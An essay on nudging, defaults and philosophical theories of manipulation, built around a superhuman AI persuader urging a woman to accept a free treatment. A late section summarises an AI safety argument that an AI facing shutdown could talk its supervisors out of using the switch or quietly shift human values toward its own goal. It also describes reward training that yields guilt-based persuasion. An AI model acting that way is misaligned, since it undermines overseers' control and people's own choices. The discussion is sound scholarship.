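# Nudging and Superhuman Persuasion Toward Accepting Free Goods

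## The free offer, the refusal and the persuader

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people pick, without removing any option or making one much more expensive or difficult to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea mainly with helpful institutions in mind, such as an employer that wants its staff to save for retirement or a school that wants children to eat more fruit. Philosophers have since argued about whether such help respects people or manipulates them. Most of them assumed a helper with modest tools, such as a form to fill in or a shelf at eye level. Advances in artificial intelligence raise the question of how the argument changes when the helper is much better at persuading people than any human.

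A free good isolates the problem because price cannot explain a refusal. Suppose a health service offers everyone a safe, free yearly treatment that prevents most diseases of old age. Nearly everyone accepts, but Ruth declines. Her refusal endangers nobody else because these diseases are not contagious.

The persuader is the agent that makes the offer. It wishes Ruth well and has ruled out force and threats, but little else. It writes the letters, decides what happens if Ruth doesn't answer them, and can talk with her for as long as she will listen.

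### Two ways to measure what Ruth loses

Suppose Ruth can expect fifteen more healthy years without the treatment and thirty with it. If she refuses the free treatment, she will have fifteen fewer years than she could have had, which is an enormous loss and one she seems to bring on herself. Yet she loses nothing relative to the life she was already going to lead. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in the baseline, the situation against which one measures the outcome.

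Philosophers disagree over which baseline to use when judging harm. On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh describes this as by far the more prominent view. On this account, Ruth's refusal looks like self-harm, because she would have had the extra years if she hadn't refused. On the temporal account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than before. Unruh notes that few philosophers take this account seriously, because the counterexamples seem fatal. Immerman gives one such counterexample in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, in which a doctor's treatment slows a patient's worsening disease without stopping it. The patient ends up worse off than before, even though the treatment plainly helped.

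A careless version of Ruth's defence would have the same flaw. Without treatment, Ruth will be frailer in ten years than she is today, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows a loss. But ageing causes that loss, and she would have aged even if nobody had ever made her an offer. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version of the temporal account that avoids this flaw, on which an event harms a person only if it causes them to be worse off than they were. Ruth's refusal then seems harmless, unless one counts it as a cause of every illness it fails to prevent.

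The counterfactual account has a weakness of its own, and unfortunately for anyone who wants to call Ruth's refusal self-harm, it concerns cases much like hers. In an example from Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, Batman doesn't give Robin any new golf clubs. Robin would have been better off with them, yet Batman has done him no harm. Klocksiem tries to save the account by separating the question of whether a harm exists from the question of who is responsible for it. Immerman changes the baseline: an act harms a person if they end up worse off than they would have been had the agent simply let them be. Immerman is thinking of two people, but the idea carries over to one. If Ruth stays at home on the day of the appointment, she does nothing to herself, so she passes up a benefit and inflicts no harm. (This doesn't show that she chooses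 well. Immerman allows that a failure to help, such as neglecting a pet, can be very wrong.)

Refusing a good looks much like an injury once everyone else has it, probably in part because what counts as normal has changed. Robert Nozick's influential 1969 essay on coercion took as its baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion illustrates this with a salesman who will provide a holiday only to customers who pay. Going without a free holiday is normal, so a customer who declines is no worse off than usual. Ruth is in the same position in the first year of the treatment. Thirty years later, if everyone she knows is healthy at ninety, an old age full of illness is no longer normal, and the same refusal now seems to leave her worse off than normal, although her own prospects without the treatment may not have changed.

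### Why people turn down free things

Ruth may have a fact wrong, perhaps believing in a side effect that doesn't exist or expecting a bill later. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (2024) reports ten studies with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran, in which very high wages, very cheap flights and free money put people off because they imagined a hidden catch. In one experiment, researchers paid people to eat a free cookie. One of the researchers recounts in RNZ's *Too good to be true?* that some people wondered whether the cookies were poisonous. Others expected to owe the giver a favour. According to Scientific American, people became more willing to take suspiciously cheap flights when they learned that the seats were very uncomfortable, which gave them a reason for the low price. Cookies and flights are very different from medical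 treatment, but if only suspicion keeps Ruth away, honestly explaining who pays for the treatment and why might be enough to change her mind.

Ruth may also have nothing against the treatment and simply never get round to it, or she may dread the needle. Small obstacles seem to matter even when people stand to gain. Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, let people choose their payment for a survey: a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 gift card, a guaranteed $5 card (the same expected value), or nothing. More than twice as many chose the lottery as chose the guaranteed card. Because most people dislike risk, Alston and colleagues suspect that something else explains the choice, such as the hassle of claiming the money. They infer this from small sums, and fear of a needle is different from the hassle of redeeming a gift card. In both cases, though, the person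 may well wish a week later that they had gone ahead.

Or Ruth may refuse because of something she values. Her faith may forbid the treatment, or she may think of a natural old age as part of who she is. The law sometimes overrides religious refusals of medical treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism mentions that minors must have blood transfusions even if their religion forbids it, but Ruth is an adult.

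Ruth might also not want her health to depend, year after year, on the persuader's goodwill. This is easy to confuse with the cookie-eaters' worry about owing a favour. If she thinks the persuader will one day ask for something in return, she is mistaken. But if she knows it never will and still doesn't want to live on its gifts, her refusal is settled, meaning that it rests on her lasting values and would survive accurate information and time to think.

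All of these refusals look the same on a form. Ruth may talk about nature when she is really afraid of needles, or mention the needle because she would rather not discuss God with a clinic. Real refusals probably often mix several reasons. The Encyclopedia's entry on paternalism uses John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to walk across a damaged bridge to explain soft paternalism. On this view, the state may interfere with someone only to find out whether they are acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. By that standard, the persuader may ask Ruth for her reasons and make sure that she has the facts. Once it knows that her refusal is settled, it may not interfere further.

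### Ways of changing what someone does

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the robber's "Your money or your life" as the standard example. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. By this test the persuader has made Ruth an offer, because when she declines she keeps the life she already had. Some philosophers hold that offers can coerce too. Kiener describes Zimmerman's view that an offer is coercive when the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, for example by offering badly paid work while blocking every other job. The persuader would be doing something similar if it closed the ordinary hospitals and left untreated people with nowhere else to go, but the example assumes that it doesn't.

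Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and evidence they can assess. A friend who shows you on the timetable that the last train leaves at ten is persuading you rationally.

Nudges change choice architecture, the way options are arranged and described when someone chooses. The standard example comes from *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003). A cafeteria director discovers that the order of the food affects what people take, and puts the fruit before the desserts. Thaler and Sunstein would even let the director move the desserts to another spot, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, as long as the desserts are not hard to find.

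A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Most American workplace savings plans used to enrol only employees who filled in a form. Some employers instead enrolled everyone who did not opt out. In one study that Thaler and Sunstein cite, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent after this change. Where the employer adds money of its own, most employees eventually join under either rule, which suggests that many who hadn't joined at first were slow rather than opposed.

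Framing means describing the same facts in one way rather than another. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) note that patients are far more likely to agree to risky surgery when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. Doctors are also susceptible to this effect.

Defaults and frames of this kind are neither threats nor arguments, so philosophers ask whether they are manipulative, that is, whether they work through some fault or weakness in how a person decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds no consensus on which nudges are manipulative.

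### Libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein defended nudging in their two 2003 papers under the name "libertarian paternalism", which they expected most economists to consider a contradiction. They argue mainly that planners often can't avoid influencing people. A cafeteria director, for example, has to put some food first. The director could choose the order that leaves customers best off, a random order, or the order most likely to make them obese, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two.

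The cafeteria director has to arrange the food in some order. Similarly, the persuader's letter to Ruth has to begin with some fact, and some rule has to cover the case in which she doesn't reply. But nobody has to ring her a second time, so the argument doesn't extend to that call.

The paternalist part of libertarian paternalism is the claim that institutions may try to steer people toward choices that make them better off. The claim now usually includes the phrase "as judged by themselves", which Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, gives as the test a nudge should meet. The phrase isn't in Thaler and Sunstein's 2003 essay and became prominent with their 2008 book *Nudge*. In the essay, they wanted "better off" to be "measured as objectively as possible", and counted a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities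 and no lack of willpower.

For Ruth the difference in wording could decide the matter. Measured objectively, in years of health, the treatment wins. Judged by Ruth herself, it wins if she has misread a leaflet or keeps putting off the appointment, since she would presumably be glad of the correction. It fails if her refusal is settled. (What people's own judgement amounts to is itself in dispute, and Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, concedes that the criterion is somewhat ambiguous.)

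The libertarian clause is that people should be free to opt out. Sunstein and Thaler call their paternalism "relatively weak and nonintrusive" because it blocks no choices and, in its most cautious forms, places only trivial burdens on anyone who wants something else. They also want people to be able to opt out because planners can be confused or ill-motivated, and the freedom to reject a plan gives people some protection from a bad one.

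### A persuader stronger than any human

Here, "far more persuasive than any human" means meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, the bar Linch (2026) sets in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*. Examples include being a better politician than Bill Clinton or a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai. Meeting this bar doesn't require hypnosis or a sentence that no one can resist. Linch puts current AI systems within the human range.

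The persuader predicts Ruth better than a human could, so it has a good idea which objection she will raise and which relative's opinion she cares about. It has more arguments than any doctor and can find one that fits each thing she says. Unlike Ruth, it never gets tired, so it can raise the subject every year for the rest of her life and be as courteous the fortieth time as the first. These advantages make each refusal less likely to last, whatever it is based on, though they don't guarantee that she will give in on a particular day.

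Several of the safeguards in ordinary nudging seem to assume a weaker persuader. The fruit at the front of the cafeteria is the same for every customer, and a person who wants dessert can walk past it. Sunstein and Thaler point out that competition also limits the cafeteria's director, since a cafeteria with healthy but terrible food will lose its customers. A persuader that gives away something nobody else can supply doesn't face that limit. Sunstein and Thaler also use refusals as evidence. When planners can't measure welfare directly, one of their suggestions is to choose the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of, because those who stay are satisfied enough to leave it alone. That inference is reasonable when opting out only takes filling in a form or reaching for a different shelf. But if the persuader can talk nearly anyone round, few people will opt out whether the arrangement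 is good or bad.

Ruth is as legally free to decline as before, and declining is no more burdensome. It is unclear how much of people's protection under ordinary nudging came from that freedom, and how much came from nudgers not being very good at changing minds.

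## When influence counts as manipulation

Suppose Ruth declines the treatment, then signs the form a year later, after several conversations with the persuader. Nobody threatened her, and she could have kept saying no. If the persuader wronged her, the wrong must be in how it changed her mind, and the obvious charge is manipulation.

People use the word "manipulation" for a wide range of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with Irving, who has tried and failed to persuade Tonya to do something by giving her reasons. It lists ten things he might try next, including charming her, exaggerating, making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most people would call most of these manipulative, but lying and sulking work so differently that it is hard to say what they have in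 common.

It would be simple to say that manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion. But then anyone who also thinks that manipulation is always wrong has to condemn everything except argument, and few people would accept that. It would be just as simple to define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful killing. The trouble is that the persuader would have to settle whether a tactic was wrong before it could tell whether the tactic was manipulative, so the word could never serve as a reason against anything. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions on roughly this ground, and according to the Encyclopedia most philosophers share his preference. They look instead for some feature of an influence that one could check without already knowing whether the influence was wrong. (Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, has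 proposed two candidates of his own.)

### Bypassing reason

Because manipulation differs from rational persuasion, one natural view is that it bypasses a person's reason altogether. Taken literally, an influence bypasses reason when it changes what someone does without any input from their capacity to weigh reasons. The standard example, which nearly everyone would call manipulation, is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. A message flashes on Ruth's television too briefly for her to see, and the next morning she finds herself booking an appointment.

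Hardly anything else would qualify, though. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, and her guilt is one of the things she considers. None of his ten tactics bypasses her deliberation completely, and real hypnosis and subliminal messages are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation suggests. A persuader could lie to Ruth every day without this version of the test counting it as manipulation.

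The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a looser definition, which the Encyclopedia quotes. Manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The guilt trip now counts as manipulation, because something that isn't a reason influences Tonya's decision. But if every non-rational influence perverts a decision, much that seems innocent counts too. A job candidate wears a suit to the interview, although one day's suit is almost no evidence of what the candidate is usually like. A gruesome picture of smoking's effects may move someone who already knew all the facts.

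One could reply that emotions are part of reasoning well, so the picture does appeal to reason. That seems right, but then one has to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is roughly what the test was supposed to determine.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about technology in 2019, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In the Encyclopedia, Noggle calls theirs an especially influential version of the idea. Suppose the persuader notices that Ruth trusts people who talk the way her late sister did, and slips a few of the sister's expressions into its letters. Ruth warms to the letters and never works out why. She can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about, which explains fairly well what is wrong with it.

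The usual objection is that much manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on and gives in anyway. Some philosophers answer that the intention has to be hidden even if the influence isn't. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that let them deny what they are trying to do. But the teenager's intention is obvious, and so is the persuader's. Ruth knows that the persuader is trying to get her to have the treatment, and it would tell her if she asked. A test that requires hidden intentions would therefore count almost nothing it did as manipulation.

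Whether an influence is hidden also depends on who uses it and on whom. A person is less likely to notice an influence when the influencer understands her better than she understands herself. Ruth might see through a salesman who clumsily imitated her sister, but miss the same trick from a more skilled persuader.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that a manipulator leads someone astray. A person has three psychological "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. People should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. Their desires should match their own judgment about what they have most reason to do. Their emotions should fit the facts and draw their attention to what matters most. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever further from its ideal.

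Noggle's best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Without lying outright, Iago uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, then exploits the jealousy that this false belief produces. A person can also manipulate someone with true statements. Noggle imagines Jack and Jill discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. What he says is true, but her job has nothing to do with the holidays, so he has drawn her attention to the wrong thing.

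Anne Barnhill's later definition, which the Encyclopedia quotes, is close to this one. She adds that the person falls short of the ideals in ways that typically go against her self-interest, or are likely to in the present context. If a benevolent persuader frightens Ruth out of all proportion to the danger, and she goes on to live thirty healthy years, the fright probably served her interests. It still seems to be manipulation on Barnhill's definition, because exaggerated fear typically goes against people's self-interest.

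In Noggle's 1996 version, the ideal settings are the ones the manipulator considers ideal. The philosopher Michael Klenk points out in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this makes manipulation parallel to deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes is true. It also means the theory doesn't need objective norms for emotions.

This rule is generous to the persuader. If it sincerely believes that Ruth ought to be terrified of dementia, it doesn't manipulate her by terrifying her, even if a sensible person would stay calm. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, on which her terror has to fit the actual danger. Under that standard, sincerity doesn't excuse the persuader, but applying it requires knowledge that it isn't clear anyone has. As Noggle concedes, reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, hope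 or worry.

The main counterexamples are peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does as he wants, and he means it. She correctly believes that she will lose him if she refuses, and her distress fits the facts. Noggle explains milder cases as faults of attention. When Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, he is trying to make her give his wishes more attention than they deserve. It is harder to find such a fault in Tonya, because the threat to her friendship is real.

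### Pressure short of coercion

Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 book on informed consent, which contains one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation, gives an example that works through pressure. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but is intimidated, wants a better relationship with the doctor, and agrees. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so Faden and her co-authors classify such cases as manipulation rather than coercion. Joel Feinberg likewise placed manipulation on a scale of force, below coercion and next to persuasion.

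Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Iago, for example, tricks Othello without putting any pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Some pressure also seems fine. A sister who says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding is pressing you to come, but she is also telling you something you should probably take into account.

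Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition deals with both problems. Under it, to manipulate someone is to deceive them or to play on a supposed weakness, and pressure counts only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. This covers far more cases than either half would alone, but it doesn't explain why two such different things both count as manipulation.

Rudinow also describes a case that is awkward for most of these tests. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist on duty realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, yet the psychiatrist has no false beliefs and reasons well. He influenced her only by changing her situation.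 Claudia Mills would rather reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on the mind, while others also speak of manipulating situations. Noggle thinks much work remains to establish exactly how the two differ and whether the difference matters morally.

### Failing to track reasons

Other accounts hold that manipulation is hostile to reason but not that it must bypass reason. Moti Gorin, quoted in the Encyclopedia, describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, the manipulator picks a method because it works, regardless of whether it points the other person toward good reasons. Suppose the persuader drafts a thousand letters and sends Ruth the one most likely to get her signature. That letter may be entirely true, but only by coincidence, because the persuader would have sent a false one if it had been more likely to get her signature.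 This looks like manipulation on Gorin's account even if Ruth reads the letter carefully and reasons well about it.

Under Hanna's condition, at least for certain types of manipulation, the influencer intentionally uses non-rational means, and these make the target's deliberation worse. The job candidate's suit is then not manipulative as long as it doesn't make the interviewers' deliberation worse. The gruesome picture is not manipulative either if it helps a smoker take seriously what he already knew.

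In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) argues that manipulation need not bypass rational agency. He observes that getting you drunk or hitting you on the head could shut down your reasoning, but neither would be manipulation. A manipulator needs the victim's reasoning to work. Tom Sawyer, for example, pretends to enjoy painting Aunt Polly's fence and relies on his friends to conclude that the work is enjoyable. They then decide for themselves to paint it.

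Renzo gives three versions of a story. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In the second, Bianca's evidence comes from an optical illusion. In the third, Al passes on the evidence in good faith after making a reasonable mistake. Each time, Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. She reasons just as well when Al lies to her as when she sees an illusion, so if manipulation had to damage or bypass her reasoning, even the lie would not count as manipulation. Sarah Buss had argued along these lines that manipulated people still act autonomously. Renzo grants this but thinks the lie is different, because someone is using Bianca's good reasoning to make her miss the reasons she actually has. In his 2025 work, as summarised in the Encyclopedia, he describes the manipulator as taking over a person's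 agency and turning it against itself.

On Renzo's view, people can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. As an example of the second, he describes someone who gets a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy, which the colleague does only to impress the boss. It follows that the persuader could manipulate Ruth into a treatment that she has every reason to take. If it got her to sign by suggesting that the neighbours laugh at people who refuse, it would have manipulated her even though she would gain the extra years.

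All of these accounts leave open which reasons count. Suppose Ruth declines because she doesn't want to depend on the persuader. If her reasons are whatever is in fact best for her, and more years of health are best, she is already failing to respond to her reasons, and an influence that makes her respond to them may not be manipulation. The same influence could be a clear case of manipulation if her reasons come from her own values. The Encyclopedia lists several more notions of reason, and Noggle writes there that the approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders choose among them.

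Klenk's *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021) defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. On this view, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This explains how manipulation can be open, since the nagging teenager doesn't care whether nagging gives his parents a reason to buy the phone. But the definition may cover too much, because the job candidate probably gave no thought to whether a suit reveals any reason to hire someone.

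Noggle later proposed, in his Mistake Account of 2025, that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure produces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. A father acts akratically if he buys the phone to stop the nagging even though he thinks he shouldn't.

It is less clear that pressure always works this way. The patient in the 1986 example takes the drug partly to stay on good terms with the doctor, which could be a sensible goal. A patient who thinks that taking it is best on balance may not be making a mistake, yet the doctor's behaviour seems just as manipulative. Noggle himself writes in the Encyclopedia that it remains to be seen whether this part of the theory will prove convincing.

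### Whether an AI can manipulate without meaning to

Most of these definitions refer to what the manipulator intends, and it is unclear whether an AI system intends anything. Intent is a hard requirement to apply even to humans. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends this. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate others by aiming to get their own way while being reckless about the means, even if they are unaware of having this aim.

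In the Encyclopedia, Noggle imagines an algorithm that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever gets the most people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could easily end up using tricks that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises the same problem for conversational systems, which may influence people in ways that no human intended.

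One could require intent and conclude that the algorithm manipulates nobody, or one could drop the requirement. Noggle expects many people to find both answers unappealing. Some philosophers say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". On Klenk's account, the algorithm literally manipulates people to the extent that it operates without regard to whether it gives them reasons. Another option is to call the system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent such behaviour. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts with the person being influenced and argues that their behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, whether or not the technology has intentions.

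Conscious intent seems a poor guide to whether Ruth's persuader is manipulating her. By assumption it wishes her well, and it may sincerely mean only to inform her. But if its makers trained it by rewarding it whenever someone accepted the treatment, it could have learned ways of talking that work by making people feel guilty, without planning to use guilt, much as Joan never planned to use her presents. This could count as manipulation under a test based on carelessness or on what happens to Ruth's reasoning.

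### Doubts about drawing a line

Because of the many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen has since built a theory on a similar idea. According to the Encyclopedia, his view is that to see an influence as manipulation is to see one person operating another like a machine. The comparison fits better when, for instance, the influencer exploits a psychological vulnerability, or the influence is opaque, unwelcome or out of place. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many come in degrees, so manipulation has no sharp boundary. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, because it eases a lot of social friction. His examples include calming someone's insecurities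 by non-rational means so that a conversation can go well.

Because no line separates manipulation from other influence, a persuader can't rely on a rule to stay on the right side of it. It could still consider which of Cohen's features a tactic has, and how strongly. In 2022, Barnhill similarly recommended, for practical purposes, identifying the particular feature that people object to and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

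Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday word. He wants a legal right against some forms of manipulation, however, and thinks that an approximate definition is good enough for that. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers one: manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Nearly everything depends on what "respect" means here, and the other tests are in effect attempts to spell it out. But a law can start with the flagrant cases and leave the rest for later. (As to why manipulation is wrong, Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues both that it insults people's dignity and that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake.)

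People can also misuse the concept of manipulation, however they define it. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of suspecting manipulation mainly because consumers had made choices they considered irrational. Similarly, if Ruth refuses, the persuader might decide that her congregation manipulated her, and if she accepts, the congregation might say the same about the persuader. Neither could know this from her choice alone.

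### The everyday concept and free will

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more basic worry in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of how people choose, in which each person has a self whose wants have no earlier causes. He thinks this picture comes from a habit of treating our own feelings, including surprise, as properties of things in the world. Because we can't predict exactly what other people will do, they seem inherently unpredictable, as if their choices began with them. In this picture, manipulation means that the causes of a person's act trace back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ruth about what a button does and she presses it, the pressing seems to be Bob's doing.

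No such starting point exists, because people's deepest wants have causes in their bodies and surroundings. The more someone knows about those causes, the less the picture fits. Byrnes gives the example of hunger. If he thinks about the hormone his empty stomach releases, he may see himself as something of a puppet. A persuader that could predict Ruth in detail might always see her that way. Anything it told her, honest or not, would be another cause whose effect it could foresee.

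Byrnes adds that people tend to call an interaction "counsel" when it seems good and "manipulation" when it seems bad. People who become skilled at changing what others want usually use the skill, and think of themselves as inspiring or charismatic.

Suppose an AI's supervisors want to shut it down. The AI could disable the switch or talk them out of wanting to use it. An obedient AI would do neither, but its designers can't rule out the second unless they can distinguish manipulation from good advice. Byrnes fears that an AI with its own goal and a desire not to manipulate people would gradually shift human norms toward that goal while regarding this as helpful counsel.

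Byrnes considers several replacements for the everyday concept and finds none that solves his problem. Designers could penalise the AI for any difference between people's values and what those values would have been if it had done nothing. But even a fact can change what someone wants, so this would discourage the AI from sharing a lot of honest information. Designers could instead build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and he thinks beliefs and desires are too entangled for the AI to care only about beliefs.

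A third baseline is what a person would conclude given endless time to reflect in good conditions. Influence would be counsel if it moved her toward that conclusion and manipulation if it moved her away. The idea of a settled refusal is similar but less demanding, since it assumes only an ordinary amount of time to think. Byrnes thinks the proposal is worth considering, but he questions whether endless reflection has a definite result, and he has no idea how to train an AI to care about that result.

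One commenter on the post thinks a proper definition of manipulation should exist. The commenter argues that a general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that it would be hopeless at complicated tasks if the part working on one subproblem could take over the others whenever that helped. Any capable mind must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other. Byrnes replies that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that a person working on a subgoal normally keeps the larger goal in mind. The commenter calls their own argument frustratingly non-constructive, since it doesn't indicate what the definition would be.

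Byrnes's argument seems to threaten some of the philosophers' tests more than others. Renzo also accepts that people are never the source of their reasons "all the way down", because they always respond to their circumstances, but his account doesn't need them to be. Al knows that his evidence about the bomb is false, whatever caused Bianca to care about innocent lives. So when the persuader misleads Ruth about a fact, that probably counts as manipulation even if her choices have causes.

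Changes to Ruth's values are harder to judge. Renzo considers only manipulators who take the victim's goals as they are, and sets aside those who implant new values, as in the brainwashing of child soldiers. If the persuader talked Ruth out of her faith, or out of minding her dependence on it, it would be changing the goals used to judge its influence, which is the kind of case that worries Byrnes.

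### What one would need to know

Each test depends on different facts about an act of influence. Ruth could supply some of them, but others concern how the persuader chose its methods, which she can't observe.

| Test | Fact needed about the act of influence |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, literally | Whether the person's capacity to weigh reasons played any part in the decision |
| Perverting the decision (Raz) | Whether something non-rational distorted how the person decided |
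| Hidden influence | Whether the person noticed the influence or could easily have noticed it |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Whether the influencer tried to move one of these away from its ideal, and who sets the ideal |
| Pressure | How hard or awkward the influencer made it to refuse |
| Not tracking reasons (Gorin) | Whether the person's reasons played any part in the choice of method |
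| Worse deliberation (Hanna) | Whether the influencer intentionally used non-rational means that made the person deliberate worse |
| Agency turned against itself (Renzo) | What the person had reason to do, and whether the influencer meant her to miss it or to do it for the wrong reason |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Whether the influencer cared if the method revealed reasons |
| Mistake Account | Whether the influence worked through a faulty mental state or an act against the person's own better judgment |
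| No sharp boundary (Cohen) | How many of the typical features the influence has, and how strongly |
| Working definition for law (Sunstein) | Whether the influence respected the person's capacity to reflect and deliberate |

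## Defaults and the freedom to opt out

Suppose the health service stops asking people whether they want the treatment and instead books everyone an appointment, which they can cancel. Ruth gets a letter with a date and time. Nobody has argued with her or lied to her, and she can still refuse. But some people who would have said no if asked won't cancel the appointment.

### Why people stay with a default

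Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, distinguish three ways a default can work. The first is effort, because cancelling takes more of it than doing nothing. The second is an implied recommendation. People often assume that whoever set the default thinks they should keep it, and they are less likely to keep it if they distrust that person. The third is a sense of ownership. People tend to judge other options against what they already have, and a loss usually feels bigger than a gain of the same size. Once the letter arrives, Ruth may feel that cancelling means giving up an appointment that is hers, even though she didn't miss having one a week earlier.

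Making it easier to cancel deals with the effort. It does little about the recommendation or the sense of ownership.

### The cost of leaving

In a simple model, a person leaves the default only if the benefit of leaving exceeds the effort. Both can be measured in minutes, so Ruth's benefit is the longest time she would be willing to spend cancelling. Suppose the health service covers 10,000 people, of whom 300 would decline the treatment if asked, and their benefits from leaving are spread evenly from 0 to 60 minutes. If cancelling takes 15 minutes, the 75 people whose benefit is below 15 minutes will stay. If it takes one minute, only 5 will stay.

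The people who stay are those who mind least. With a 15-minute opt-out, the 75 people who stay give up an average of seven and a half minutes' worth of benefit each, or a little over nine hours in total. The other 225 spend 15 minutes each on cancelling, or about 56 hours in total, so most of the burden falls on people who leave. If Ruth's faith forbids the treatment, she is presumably among those who mind most and will cancel either way.

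This is fairly reassuring, but the model assumes that people know about the appointment and cancel as soon as doing so is worth the effort. Someone who never opens the letter will stay booked however easy it is to cancel. Someone who keeps meaning to cancel next week may also stay booked, because cancelling takes effort now for a later benefit.

The model also leaves out the recommendation that a default can imply. Suppose people take the appointment as advice, and this lowers the benefit they expect from leaving by the equivalent of 10 minutes of effort. They then leave only if the benefit they originally expected exceeds the effort of cancelling plus those 10 minutes.

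| Time needed to cancel | Number of the 300 who stay, without implied advice | Number who stay, with implied advice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75 | 125 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 55 |
| None | 0 | 50 |

In an invented example, 50 people keep the default even when opting out takes no effort. A sense of ownership would also add to that number. The example illustrates why a rule that opting out must be easy gives only partial protection.

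The default may not have wronged those 50 people. If the service booked the appointments because it has good evidence that the treatment suits nearly everyone, those people have learned something relevant from the default and may be right to stay. But if the service booked the appointments to save on paperwork, they have mistaken an administrative decision for medical advice.

### Pensions and organ donors

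*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) is the source of the rise in pension enrolment that Thaler and Sunstein cite. The paper compares employees hired before and after an American company began enrolling people automatically. The default affected how people saved as well as whether they did. A substantial fraction of employees hired under the new rule kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice.

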